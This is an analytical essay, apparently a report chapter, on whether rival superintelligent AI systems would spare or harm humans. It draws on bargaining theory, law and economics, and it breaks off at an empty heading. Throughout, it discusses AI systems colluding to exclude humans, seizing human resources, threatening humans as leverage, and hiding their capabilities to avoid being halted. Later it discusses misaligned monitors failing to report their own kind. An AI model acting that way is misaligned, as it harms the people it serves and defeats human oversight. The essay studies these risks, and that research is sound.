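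In 1839, Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia guaranteed the independence and permanent neutrality of Belgium, which had broken away from the Netherlands nine years earlier. Belgium signed the treaty but had little say in its terms and had to give up territory. It could easily have fared worse. In 1830, the French diplomat Charles de Flahaut had proposed dividing the country among its neighbours.

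Each great power preferred a neutral Belgium to one that a rival controlled. Britain, for example, didn't want France or any other great power to hold the coast opposite its own. Poland's neighbours, however, were able to take land at the same time, in shares that kept them roughly in balance. Neither strength nor goodwill explains the difference, because the great powers could have overrun either country and weren't especially fond of the Belgians.

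Two AI systems might spare humans for the same reason the great powers spared Belgium. Suppose the humans' 10 units lay between the systems, and whichever system held them could launch a surprise attack on the other. Each system might then prefer to leave humans there as a buffer, even if it didn't care about them. But the systems might find a way to divide the land safely, and they would no longer need a buffer once they had merged into a joint successor.

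The Belgian guarantee lasted 75 years, until Germany, which had taken over Prussia's obligations, invaded Belgium in 1914 to reach France. Britain then went to war with Germany. The guarantee had worked as long as every guarantor found it better to keep than to break. These two cases show that agreements among the strong can either destroy or protect an outsider. They don't show which is more common, because I chose two very different cases.

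### Would enormous growth make greed pointless?

Eric Drexler, who thinks that people can prevent collusion between AI systems, also has an argument about the terms those systems might agree on. He said in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, that fighting over resources might look silly if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many. He set out the reasoning in a 2024 essay of the same name. A "Paretotopian" outcome is his term for a future in which almost everyone is better off than today and almost no one is worse off.

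He assumes that the value of resources to a party grows with their logarithm, so each doubling adds the same amount of value. Suppose two parties each have half of all resources. Each can share future growth equally or try to grab 90% of the total, and a party whose attempt fails keeps only what it started with. If resources grow by half, sharing adds 0.41 to a party's value and a successful grab adds 0.99, so grabbing is worth the risk unless it has more than a 59% chance of failing. If resources grow a thousandfold, sharing adds 6.9 and a successful grab adds 7.5, so sharing is better if grabbing has even an 8% chance of failing.

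This is a good argument for people, most of whom would be thrilled to become 1,000 times as rich and wouldn't risk that for a chance at 1,800 times. It is weaker for an AI system that wants as many paperclips as possible and values the last one as much as the first. Such a system would attempt the grab after thousandfold growth even with a 44% chance of failure. In the 2026 scenario, the misaligned systems are closer to this than humans are, because they consider controlling whole galaxies worth a serious risk of destruction.

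But a system that values every unit equally might still leave humans alone if they had very little that it wanted. Suppose that resources in the 100-unit example grow to 100,000 and humans still have their 10. Each AI system has 49,995 and could gain 5 more by taking half of the humans' units. A chance of about 1 in 10,000 of losing everything it had gained from growth would deter it, or about 1 in 70,000 if its utility were logarithmic. So growth can make even slight human leverage very effective.

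If humans have no leverage, though, the systems can take the 10 units without risk, and they gain by doing so, however small the gain. Growth also doesn't have to reach humans. A system like A, with a weight of 10 for human holdings, would leave them 9 units out of 100,000, just as it did out of 100.

Drexler acknowledges some of these limits, saying that valuing power over others remains a problem and that rivalry over status limits the argument. He also thinks that one party's resources need not threaten another's security, even if their shares are very unequal. This claim matters most for humans, because if it doesn't hold, a small share is only as safe as the parties with larger shares allow. He states it in the essay as a conclusion, without working through the reasons.

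### A law for humans and AI systems alike

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about what AI systems will value. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he asks readers to imagine choosing a foreign country to retire to. You would check whether the things you like are cheap there and whether anyone is likely to rob you, not how its people answer surveys about their values.

Hanson expects humans to be like retired people once machines are far more capable than they are. Humans will have few skills to sell, so they will need the machines to respect their property. He thinks this could work if the machines used the same law among themselves as with humans. The world would then be so rich that even a modest "retirement income" would buy a comfortable life. *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that trade, contracts, law and treaties already let people live in peace with strangers who don't share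 their values, as long as they understand each other and know what behaviour to expect.

Hanson doesn't explain why machines that could easily rob humans would keep to this law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a blog post responding to him, gives two reasons that don't depend on human kindness. The first is that law works through a large group whose members have committed to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to win over most of this group at once, and each person they approach may report them.

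The other reason is that a system may fear being robbed next. Suppose five AI systems have 18 units each and humans have 10. If the systems rob the humans and split the proceeds equally, each gains 2 units and has 20. But they have also shown that a majority can rob a minority, and four of them might later rob the fifth. A system that puts its chance of being the fifth above 10% expects to lose more than the 2 units it gained, because it would lose all 20.

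The post also explains when this protection would fail. A few very strong systems could organise a robbery much more easily than millions of weak ones. With only two equally strong systems, as in the original example, neither could form a majority against the other, so neither would fear setting a precedent. An obvious dividing line is also dangerous, because everyone can see where the robbery would stop. If the systems robbed only humans, each system could feel fairly safe afterwards. The post therefore recommends a wide variety of machines and human-machine mixtures, and warns strongly against separate laws for humans and AI systems. The Foresight Institute makes the related point that an entity has an interest in upholding a common framework if it is a small player among many.

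Superintelligent systems might be very good at the kind of conspiracy this law is meant to prevent. People find it hard to secretly win over a majority because they can't read each other's minds or make promises that others can check. If AI systems can do both, as Yudkowsky expects, they could agree to exclude humans from the law and, in the same agreement, guarantee that no AI system would be excluded next. An abstract for a University of Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), argues more generally that people value law partly because they are biased, can handle only so much information and struggle to coordinate in large numbers, and that agents without these weaknesses have less reason to value it.

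Even perfect respect for property might not be enough to protect humans. Hanson himself lists being outbid by the rich among the fears that remain even in peace. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, another reply to Hanson, argues that an AI that wanted humans to do well would in principle be far better for them than one that only traded with them. Law might be a decent fallback if nobody can build an AI that cares about humans, but values still matter.

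### Rights for AI systems

Hanson's argument assumes that a shared legal system exists. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose starting one by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Corporations already have these rights, though they are not human and do not have human goals.

Salib and Goldstein begin with a conflict between humans and AI systems of about human level. Under current law, a company owns its AI system and can switch it off or retrain it at any time. If the system shares 40% of the company's goals and the company could have one that shares 80%, the company has a strong reason to do so. The system therefore has a reason to resist, and humans have a reason to disable it first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by trying to disable the other, although both would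 be better off if neither tried.

Threatening the system with punishment doesn't help much, because it already expects humans to switch it off. Humans also can't credibly promise to respect a right not to be switched off as AI systems become more capable, and such a right makes the system better off only by making humans correspondingly worse off.

An agreement to trade benefits both sides. Humans might supply computing power in return for a cure for a cancer, and the prospect of more such deals gives both sides a reason to keep the peace. Suppose an AI system expects trade with humans to bring it 2 units of value a year for 50 years, while defeating them would bring it 60 units once. It would gain 100 units by trading, so it does better by not attacking.

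Contracts with humans could also change what AI systems want from one another. Humans would still be outsiders to any plot to destroy them, but many of the systems involved would be their business partners. A system with thousands of contracts with humans would lose them if it joined the plot, so the other systems would have to compensate it.

If the system needs humans less and trade is worth only 1 unit a year, it will gain 50 units from trade over the same period, and attacking is better. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans may have something to sell for longer than most people expect. But the right to own property might shorten that time by letting AI systems buy the mines, factories and power stations they had depended on humans for.

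Salib and Goldstein concede that a contract in which humans and AI systems promised not to destroy each other couldn't be enforced, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Courts can settle a dispute over a late delivery because the losing party expects the state to be stronger than itself. A superintelligent system stronger than the state would obey the courts only if it chose to. Salib and Goldstein see the rights they propose as a foundation for further law, not as a complete solution.

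### A much larger audience

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers whether a superintelligent system might have to take into account beings more powerful than itself, which could be alien superintelligences, gods, or, if the world is a computer simulation, whoever is running it. He calls these beings the *cosmic host* and suggests that they may have norms, perhaps reached by agreement among themselves. He thinks humans have moral and practical reasons to build a superintelligence that respects these norms.

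If the norms protected weaker beings, a system that didn't care about humans might still spare them to stay on good terms with the host. It wouldn't need to be very sure that the host existed. If sparing humans used a billionth of its resources, the upper end of Christiano's guess, it would have reason enough to spare them as long as harming them carried more than a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything as punishment. Several AI systems that reasoned this way could agree to protect humans even if none of them cared about humans.

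But nobody knows what the host would want, if it exists. Its norms might require a superintelligence to make better use of the land that humans occupy. Bostrom warns that caring only about the welfare of humans and other life on Earth may be wrong, so his argument isn't meant to guarantee human safety. If the chance that the host wants humans spared is as small as one in a billion, an equally small chance that it wants the opposite cancels it out. The host would also have to notice what happened on Earth and be able to respond. A system that became confident that no host exists would lose this reason to spare humans.

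### Who would enforce the terms?

While humans still have leverage, they can punish a system that breaks a promise to them. Suppose system B promises to leave the humans' 10 units alone because the humans could wreck 15 units of its equipment. If B later learns to protect its equipment, it no longer has a reason to keep the promise. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a party can't credibly promise to keep a deal later, when it may be stronger. Humans who foresaw this would have little trust in the promise and might attack while they still could.

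System A's care for humans doesn't have this problem. A will want them to have their 9 units next year for the same reason it does today. But if B becomes much stronger than A, B could take both A's units and the humans'. Humans would then depend on A's ability to defend the deal as well as on its care.

A joint successor could remove this danger. If the successor gave equal weight to A's and B's goals, it would value human holdings at 10 × ln(1 + *h*), as A does, and would choose to leave humans 9 units without a court or army forcing it to. By contrast, a promise that B had made only because of human leverage would not protect humans after the merger unless someone had built it into the successor's goals.

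The AI systems in the slowdown ending also rely on hardware to enforce their deal. The US and China replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1 or other AI systems that comply with the treaty. Once both sides have replaced a large majority of their chips, neither can attack without first winning something like a civil war. In the 2026 scenario, making enough chips takes most of a year, and governments have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power in the meantime. Even then, the systems are only fairly certain that Consensus-1 has the goals they meant to give it.

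Humans are less able than AI systems to check what they are agreeing to. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, many world leaders accept Consensus-1 because they think the treaty is narrower than it is, they can't get credible commitments from systems much cleverer than they are, and the main alternative is war. Consensus-1 eventually betrays them, though it serves Americans better because Elara-3 helped design it. Humans could use their remaining leverage to insist on a similar clause before signing, but they would need a way to check that the clause was in the successor's goals.

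## How conflict between AI systems would harm humans

In the earlier examples, two AI systems made a deal because fighting would have destroyed resources they both wanted. Countries still go to war even though war destroys things they want too. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) treats this as a puzzle, because both sides know beforehand that a war will harm them both and so should be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting.

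Suppose systems A and B both want a stock of computer chips worth 100 units. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking all of it, and each loses 10 units in the fighting. On average, each gets 40 units from a fight (half of 100, minus 10). Any split that gives A between 40 and 60 units is better for both than fighting.

Fearon thinks rational parties miss such deals mainly because they keep secrets or can't trust each other's promises. He finds a third explanation, that the prize can't be divided, less convincing.

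### Secrets and bluffs

Suppose A thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning and B thinks it has a 0.6 chance. They can't both be right, because the two chances can't add up to more than 1. But A expects 60 units from a fight and B expects 50, so neither will accept less. Together they want at least 110 units and there are only 100, so no deal is possible.

Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, holds that fully rational parties with the same information would agree on the odds. If A and B disagree, each must know something the other doesn't, and they could find a deal by sharing it. But a weak system would benefit from claiming to be strong, so the other has no reason to believe the claim.

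Telling the truth can also be dangerous. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about its opponent, but it could hardly have used that intelligence to win concessions without revealing how it planned to fight.

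Secrets can lead to war even when both sides agree on the odds of winning. Suppose each side is equally likely to win, but A doesn't know whether a war would cost B 10 units or 40. If A asks for 60 units, B will accept in either case. If A asks for 90, B will accept only if war would cost it 40. When the two costs are equally likely, asking for 90 gives A 65 units on average, so A does better by running a 50% risk of war than by asking for 60.

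### Promises that nobody can enforce

Parties with no secrets can still face a commitment problem, because one of them may have a reason to break its promise later. The possibility of a surprise attack can create this problem. Suppose two systems are dividing 100 units, and whichever strikes first has a 65% chance of winning and an expected gain of 55 units. No split would give both systems that much.

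Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 apparently believed that this advantage was great, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thinks such an advantage is more likely to leave less room for a deal, which makes other problems harder to solve.

Unequal growth is probably a more serious danger. Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide every year for ten years, and the winner of a war gets everything from then on. Each side loses 10 units by fighting. The odds are even this year, but from next year A will have a 90% chance of winning. If B fights now, it can expect 490 units, which is half of the 1,000 total minus the 10 it loses by fighting. If it waits, A can give it at most 100 units this year. After that, A needs to offer only 80 units over the other nine years, because B could expect no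 more than that from a war. B would therefore get at most 180 units by waiting, so it attacks now.

Both would prefer to share everything equally, with 500 each. But A would have no reason to keep this promise next year. As Fearon points out, a declining power in this position fears the peace terms it will have to accept, rather than an attack by its rival.

Gaining what two sides are disputing can make one of them more powerful. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more, and war followed. Chips could create the same problem between AI systems, since a system that gets more of them can become more capable. Handing them over gradually might help. Fearon finds that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer sharply changes the odds of winning.

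Some prizes are hard to divide, such as a throne or being the only superintelligent system. Parties can usually get round this by paying each other, taking turns or drawing lots. Mafia bosses, for example, have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But a lottery works only if the loser accepts the result, which brings back the commitment problem.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

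### Losses that the fighters don't count

Fearon deliberately leaves out another explanation for war, that the leaders who order it benefit while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. He thinks this explanation is very important in practice. In a war between AI systems, humans could be in the same position as those citizens.

Suppose a fight between A and B would also destroy 30 units of human property. If both systems know that the odds are even, they can make a deal, and the humans lose nothing. But the systems make the deal only to save the 20 units they would lose themselves. If A expects to win with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.6, they fight, whether humans would lose 30 units or 3,000.

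If A cares about humans, the losses they would suffer make fighting less attractive to A, so it will accept less to avoid a fight. The mistaken beliefs about the odds are the same throughout the table, and only the way human losses count changes.

| | A wants at least | B wants at least | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither system cares about humans | 60 | 50 | None |
| A counts 3 units lost by humans as 1 of its own | 50 | 50 | An even split |
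| A counts 1 unit lost by humans as 1 of its own | 30 | 50 | A gets 30 to 50 |
| Neither cares, but humans can make each pay 10 units for the damage | 50 | 40 | A gets 50 to 60 |

One system that cares can therefore be enough to prevent the war, though it may have to accept a smaller share. Leverage can also prevent the war even if no system cares, but only if the systems expect that humans could collect the 10 units afterwards. Collecting them would be hard if the winner were superintelligent.

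### From wars with humans to wars between AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a war between humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power. He doesn't extend it to much stronger systems, because the model doesn't apply when one side, like a person stepping on an anthill, loses so little by fighting that it has no reason to bargain. But two superintelligent systems could be evenly matched, so the model may fit a war between them better than a war between either of them and humans.

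Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree about who would win, because they have never fought and scores on AI tests don't translate into odds of victory. People might also fail to see AI systems as opponents they could bargain with, and so take victory for granted. Two AI systems would be less likely to make that mistake, and they might analyse evidence in more similar ways. But they would also have no earlier wars to learn from, and AI systems tend to behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, so a system might not even know how well it would fight.

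The argument about shifts in power applies almost unchanged to two AI systems. Goldstein worries that AI systems could suddenly gain new abilities as developers train them on more data with more computing power, or could speed up their own development. If system A might do this before system B, B has a reason to attack early. The two could try to agree on limits to self-improvement, but any agreement that let A improve a little would also let it gain a little power. The danger would be smaller if both systems were near the limits of what technology allows, or if they grew at the same rate.

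Goldstein also worries that humans and AI systems might be unable to keep a war limited. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies often hold back at obvious lines, such as a coast or the use of nuclear weapons, because each expects the other to do the same. Such restraint works best when the sides have similar things to lose. A country may spare its enemy's cities so that its own are spared, but an AI system may have no cities or civilians to protect.

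Two AI systems would have more in common, and might limit a war between them by, for instance, sparing each other's backup copies. But a limit like this protects only what the systems value. If neither cares about humans, neither would give anything up to have them spared, and a war that the systems consider limited could kill most people.

Goldstein mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that countries publish "price lists" for attacks. To protect humans from AI systems, such a list might match each human city to a group of data centres that would be destroyed in return. Someone would have to be able to destroy the data centres, so this again depends on humans having leverage or a strong ally.

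### How the harm reaches humans

The most direct danger is physical damage. Goldstein points out that data centres may be inside cities, where nobody could attack them without killing many people. Humans and AI systems also share power stations and communications cables. If the systems made decisions far faster than people can, humans might have no time to mediate or take shelter.

Humans could also become targets because one side needs them. Suppose AI systems A and B are in conflict, and B would lose 40% of its output without its human workers. A could do that much damage by killing them, perhaps with a disease. B's dependence on humans, which gives them leverage over it in peacetime, would give A a reason to kill them. If B didn't need humans, they would be safer from this kind of attack but have less leverage over B.

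Even if A and B never fight, they may take energy and land from humans to prepare for a war. In the first 100-unit example, if the systems have 45 units each, whichever takes the humans' 10 will have 55. A system that wouldn't bother to take these resources if it didn't expect a war might take them to stop its rival from getting them first.

An arms race can also make war look less wasteful than continued deterrence. If each system has to spend 2 units of resources a year on weapons to deter the other, it will have spent 20 units after ten years, twice what it would lose in the war. Both would save these resources if they agreed to disarm, but each would need to be sure that the other wasn't hiding weapons.

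AI systems might also use humans to fight for them. Until they have enough robots, they will need people to guard buildings, repair equipment and perhaps serve as soldiers. Each system could back a different country, or a different side in a civil war, and the people fighting might never know they were fighting for an AI system. A system that didn't care about them would count their deaths only as a loss of useful labour. As robots improve, AI systems will have less reason to use humans this way.

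### Threats against humans

The 30 units of damage in the example were a side effect of the fighting. But B might also threaten humans on purpose to get something from A.

Suppose A counts each unit that humans lose as a unit it loses itself. B threatens to destroy 30 units of human property unless A hands over 20 units of chips. A would rather lose 20 than 30, so it hands them over. If A didn't care about humans, it would refuse, and B would have no reason to threaten them. A's care for humans therefore endangers them by giving B a way to put pressure on A. B could exploit that care in other ways, such as building its data centres next to hospitals so that A wouldn't attack the data centres.

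B's threat might be a bluff, because once A has refused to pay, B would gain nothing by destroying the property and would probably lose something. But if superintelligent systems can bind themselves to keep promises, they can probably also bind themselves to carry out threats.

A could respond by binding itself never to give in. If B can check this beforehand, it has no reason to make the threat. But if A binds itself to refuse and B binds itself to carry out the threat, each before learning what the other has done, B will destroy the property, although both would have preferred to avoid this.

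Refusing to give in can hurt humans in other ways. Fearon notes that a government may fight a costly war so that others don't learn how much it wants to avoid one. A system that cares about humans might likewise let some of them come to harm to discourage later threats. It could instead hide how much it cares, but then it would have trouble proving to humans that it was on their side.

Giving in is also hard to define. In the earlier example, A gave B a larger share to avoid a deadly fight, although B hadn't threatened anyone. If A refused every deal in which its concern for humans weakened its position, it would end up in the fights it wanted to avoid.

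Threats could lead to outcomes worse than death, because one AI system might get more from another by threatening to make humans suffer than by threatening to kill them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent extreme suffering caused by advanced AI, believes that some of the largest risks of such suffering come from agents that cause it deliberately, whether to carry out a threat or for other reasons.

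Humans would not necessarily be safer if no system cared about them. In the earlier example, the deal left humans something only because A cared about them. But developers who build a system that cares about humans also need to consider how it will respond when another system threatens humans.

### Would superintelligent systems avoid war?

Superintelligent systems might be able to deal with each of Fearon's causes of war. If they can inspect each other's code and weapons, they won't have secrets. If they can bind themselves to agreements or build a joint successor, they can trust each other's promises, and so can draw lots for anything they can't divide. Two systems that could do all this reliably would have little reason to fight.

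Inspection is also risky, because A may have to reveal its defences, including the weak points, to show B that it is strong. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes this as a general difficulty in negotiations, since nobody can credibly promise not to exploit information after seeing it. The systems might avoid this problem by building an inspector that examined both of them, reported only the odds of victory and then deleted itself, but both would have to trust the inspector.

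More information doesn't always help, either. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes games in which a defender does worse with an informed AI than with no AI at all, because the AI can't credibly promise not to reveal what it knows. Two rivals could have a similar problem with inspection, because once it is possible, a system that refuses it may look weak and invite an attack.

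Without thorough inspection, AI systems could still bluff. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that AI agents have bargained in bad faith in simulations. It also warns that an agent might build trust over many small deals and then cheat when the most is at stake.

Stefan Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), argues that bargaining could fail catastrophically even between superintelligent systems aligned with their developers. He compares this to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the American and Soviet governments came close to starting a nuclear war even though both regarded it as a moral catastrophe. Torges thinks that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev couldn't have been sure of avoiding one.

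Systems may fail to reach a deal because they have different ideas of what is fair. Suppose A has an 80% chance of winning the 100 units and each side would again lose 10 in a war. Fighting would give A 70 units on average and B 10, so a deal saves 20. B wants to split the savings equally, which gives A 80 and B 20. A wants to divide all 100 units in proportion to what each would get from war, which gives A 87.5 and B 12.5. Both would do better under either rule than by fighting. But if each refuses to accept less than its own rule gives it, their demands add up to 107.5 units, more than the 100 available.

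B can have a reason to refuse 12.5 units even if it expects only 10 from a war. If A knew that B would accept any offer better than war, A could offer B barely more than 10. A system might therefore commit to refusing unfair offers, or it might have learned to refuse them in training, perhaps by imitating people.

The two systems might also start with different assumptions about how likely the other is to bluff. Harsanyi's argument that rational parties with the same information should agree doesn't apply in that case, because it takes for granted that they started with the same assumptions. Torges points out that an AI system's starting assumptions could depend on accidents of training, such as which opponents it practised against.

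Torges cites human evidence from a game in which one player offers another a share of some money, and both get nothing if the second refuses. The average offer among Western university students was usually 42–48%, but across 15 small-scale societies it ranged from 25% to 57%. People who grow up in different places evidently learn different ideas of an acceptable offer, and AI systems trained by different companies might too. The evidence that people from different cultures cooperate less well with each other is weaker, as he acknowledges, because they may simply distrust strangers.

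Torges argues that even if superintelligent systems noticed the problem and tried to agree on a common rule, each would want the rule that favoured it, so they would have to bargain over the rule first. He allows that very advanced systems might reason their way to a rule they could both accept, but he sees no guarantee that developers will build systems that reason like this.

B also has better options than always refusing. For example, it could accept A's offer of 12.5 units 57% of the time and fight otherwise. A would then get slightly less than 80 units on average, so it would do better to offer B the 20 units that B considers fair. Even if A insisted on its own rule, the chance of war would be 43% instead of 100%. Superintelligent systems could probably find better methods.

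Torges makes a good case that superintelligence doesn't guarantee peace, but he doesn't show that war is likely. The Cuban Missile Crisis ended in a deal even though neither leader could read the other's mind. Torges also notes an exception to his claim that alignment isn't enough. Two systems with identical goals, each knowing that the other shares them, would have nothing to fight over. Systems that serve rival companies or countries wouldn't meet this condition.

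The most dangerous time may come before the systems can reliably inspect each other and hold each other to agreements, while their relative power is still changing quickly. Torges thinks developers should try to prevent conflict before then. Developers may find it easier to agree than their AI systems would, because they don't yet know which bargaining rule would favour them. They could, for instance, test their systems against each other before release and fix any that bargain badly together.

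Developers could also build a single system together. Torges tends to prefer this, especially in a close race, because a single system would have no rival to bargain with. But the developers would first have to agree on its goals, and he suspects building separate, compatible systems would be easier for them.

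## Does peaceful rivalry between AI systems protect humans?

Superintelligent systems might compete for years without uniting or fighting, as companies or neighbouring states do, each with its own territory and plans. This could protect humans, because competitors often have to treat people tolerably well to keep them. The economist Henry Thompson has worked out when competition would restrain systems that don't care about humans at all.

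### When people can leave

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines a system so strong that no government can punish it. It makes paperclips from zinc that humans produce. The system can rob these humans at any time, but it can't rob an equally strong neighbouring system. Humans who have lost everything can move part of their production to the neighbour's territory.

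Each year, the system can steal everything or skim, which means taking little enough that humans stay. Let *S* be what it gets in the year it steals, *s* what it gets in each later year, after humans have moved, and *T* what it gets each year by skimming. Its patience, δ, is how much a unit next year is worth to it compared with a unit now.

Skimming for ever is worth *T* + δ*T* + δ<sup>2</sup>*T* + …, which adds up to *T*/(1 − δ). Stealing everything is worth *S* now and *s* in each later year, or *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). The system therefore skims if

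*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose humans produce 10 units a year. The system can take all 10 once and then get 4 a year, or it can skim 6 every year. Taking all 10 gives it 4 more units this year and 2 fewer in every later year. The system therefore skims if its patience, δ, satisfies 6δ ≥ 4, which means δ is at least about 0.67.

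Even then, humans lose 6 of their 10 units every year and get nothing in return. Thompson's system never pays for zinc in this case, because taking it is always more profitable.

The result also depends on how much humans can take with them when they leave, since they can't move mines. If the system would still get 5.5 units a year after they left, it would need a patience of at least 0.89 to hold back. The result also requires a neighbour that takes less, which Thompson assumes exists. He suggests that such a neighbour might want less zinc or be more benevolent, but he doesn't show that competition would produce one.

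He expects superintelligent systems to be patient, because a system with backups has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. He therefore warns that building short-sighted AI systems, as some safety researchers have proposed, could backfire by making powerful systems grab more.

But a system that expects to live forever can still have good reasons to hurry. If it can earn more than 50% a year on what it seizes, the 4 extra units will earn it more than the 2 units a year it gives up. Rivals give humans somewhere else to go, but they can also make the system less patient. If it has a 40% chance each year of losing its territory to a competitor, a unit next year is worth at most 0.6 units to it now, so it steals everything.

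### When the systems collude

The rivals might agree to turn away anyone who flees from another system. Humans would then be as trapped as they would be under a single system. Thompson still expects some restraint, citing the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a ruler who expects to stay in a village will take less than a passing bandit, who takes everything, because the ruler has an interest in what the village produces next year.

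The condition for restraint is the same as before, except that *s* is now low because people who lose everything have little reason to work. The system can also take more without losing output. In the example, it skimmed only 6 units because humans would otherwise have left. If they can't leave, it might skim 8 and let them keep just enough to continue working. The condition becomes 6δ ≥ 2, so a patience of 0.33 is enough. Collusion makes total theft less likely in this example, but it halves what humans keep in an ordinary year.

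Thompson adds that such a system might limit its own power, as some kings did, because people produce more when they know what they will be allowed to keep. By the same reasoning, he says, a patient owner would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if that raised their output. Such incentives would give humans some protection against pointless cruelty, but that is a very low standard for a good outcome.

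The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), replying to critics of their paper *AI Survival Stories*, doubt that AI systems would keep humans in lasting poverty. They ask why competition for resources that pushed humans down to subsistence wouldn't push them below it. One possible answer, from Thompson's model, is that the system stops when it would lose more than it gained by taking more.

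In Thompson's hardest case, a system has only one chance to rob humans, perhaps because many systems have weak claims to the same territory. Humans can respond by producing only enough for themselves, leaving little to steal. A system that wants more must then pay in advance. Thompson adapts this from a study of people who traded with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. Suppose trade is worth 4 units to the system on delivery, and ignoring humans is worth 3 units now. The system will pay in advance if it values a later unit at least 0.75 times as much as a present one.

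The strategy protects future output, which nobody can steal before it exists, but not the mine or the miners. A system that could seize the mine and run it, or force people to work there, wouldn't need to pay the miners.

### When humans have little to offer

These results all hold only if humans produce something that the systems want and can't get with fewer resources on their own. Thompson and Smith both rely on comparative advantage here. But suppose the system's robots could run the mine without humans and produce 7 units a year. If the system took everything, it would get 10 units in the first year and 7 in each later year, compared with 6 a year from skimming. Because taking everything would yield more in every year, the system would not leave humans alone, however patient it was.

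Thompson briefly considers a system that doesn't need anything from humans. It would have little reason to rob them, but it might harm them, for example through pollution. He suggests that humans could pay it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to find a way. But humans can't pay a system that wants nothing they have.

In Mohseni's bargaining model, competition between AI systems can help humans only up to a limit set by the AI's independence, θ. Suppose several AI systems want to work with humans, who can work with only one of them. The winner is fully productive, and the others keep only a fraction θ of their productivity. Each system raises its offer until winning is no better than losing, which happens when humans get 1 − θ of the resources.

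Competition can get humans the full value of their help, but it can't increase that value. At an independence of 0.8, it gets them 20% of the resources, twice what they needed in the earlier example, whereas a single system with all the bargaining power might have left them only 5%. At an independence of 0.95, competition gets them only 5%, and at 1 it gets them nothing, no matter how many systems are bidding.

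Mohseni also warns that copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, may bargain as a single party, so a market with a thousand AI systems might have only three or four real competitors.

### Why systems that leave humans less may spread

Rivalry also affects which systems exist in the long run. Developers copy some AI systems, modify others and retire the rest. Mohseni assumes that variants of a system grow in proportion to the resources they keep. If aligned variants leave 10% of their resources to humans, they keep 90%, while misaligned variants that leave nothing keep 100%.

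If nobody interferes, misaligned variants that start as 1% of the population make up half of it after about 44 rounds of growth, without needing to attack anyone or conspire.

Sanctions can stop misaligned variants from spreading. Mohseni counts as a sanction any loss that a misaligned variant suffers for its behaviour, such as when its developer retires it or its customers leave. Misaligned variants spread if σ*q* < *a*, where *q* is the chance of detecting such a variant, σ is the share of its resources that it then loses, and *a* is the share that aligned variants leave to humans. For example, if the chance of detection is 0.4 and a detected variant loses half of its resources, a misaligned variant expects to lose 0.2. If aligned variants give away only 0.1, misaligned variants die out.

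The protection is weaker if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because misaligned monitors don't report misaligned variants. If *z* is the misaligned share of the population, the chance of detection falls to 0.4 × (1 − *z*).

| Misaligned share | Chance of detection | A misaligned variant keeps | An aligned variant keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
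| 50% | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The tipping point is 1 − 0.1/(0.5 × 0.4), or 0.5. Misaligned variants die out below it and take over above it. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population.

Detection may also become harder as systems become more capable. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, such systems have a reason to hide their abilities, as long as hiding has little downside and they are rare enough that humans don't halt every system. This applies even to aligned systems that aim to continue their work, so catching a system hiding its abilities wouldn't show that it was misaligned.

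The more resources aligned variants give humans, the more policing they need. If they left humans a quarter of their resources, sanctions with an expected loss of 0.2 would no longer stop misaligned variants from spreading. But if humans needed only 1%, the same sanctions would work until misaligned variants made up 95% of the population. Enormous growth could therefore make it easier for a caring system to survive the competition, by shrinking the share that humans need.

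Mohseni also simulated selection during a gradual transition to AI that doesn't need humans. At the start, 80% of the systems had a care level of at least 0.99. When the mix stayed fixed, the average human became worse off than before AI about 75% of the way through the transition. With slow selection this happened at 68%, and with fast selection at 29%. The percentages depend on the numbers he chose, but they show that selection could matter a great deal.

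The weakest assumption is probably that resources alone decide which systems spread. An aligned system might keep up by investing now and giving humans more later, as long as it kept them safe in the meantime. Developers also currently decide which systems to copy, which is more like breeding dogs than natural selection. But Cappelen and colleagues point out in their original paper that developers select for usefulness, and harmless systems may not be useful. For example, if an AI system ignored humans and left for space without harming anyone, its developer would go back to work and build one that people could use.

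### One aligned system among several

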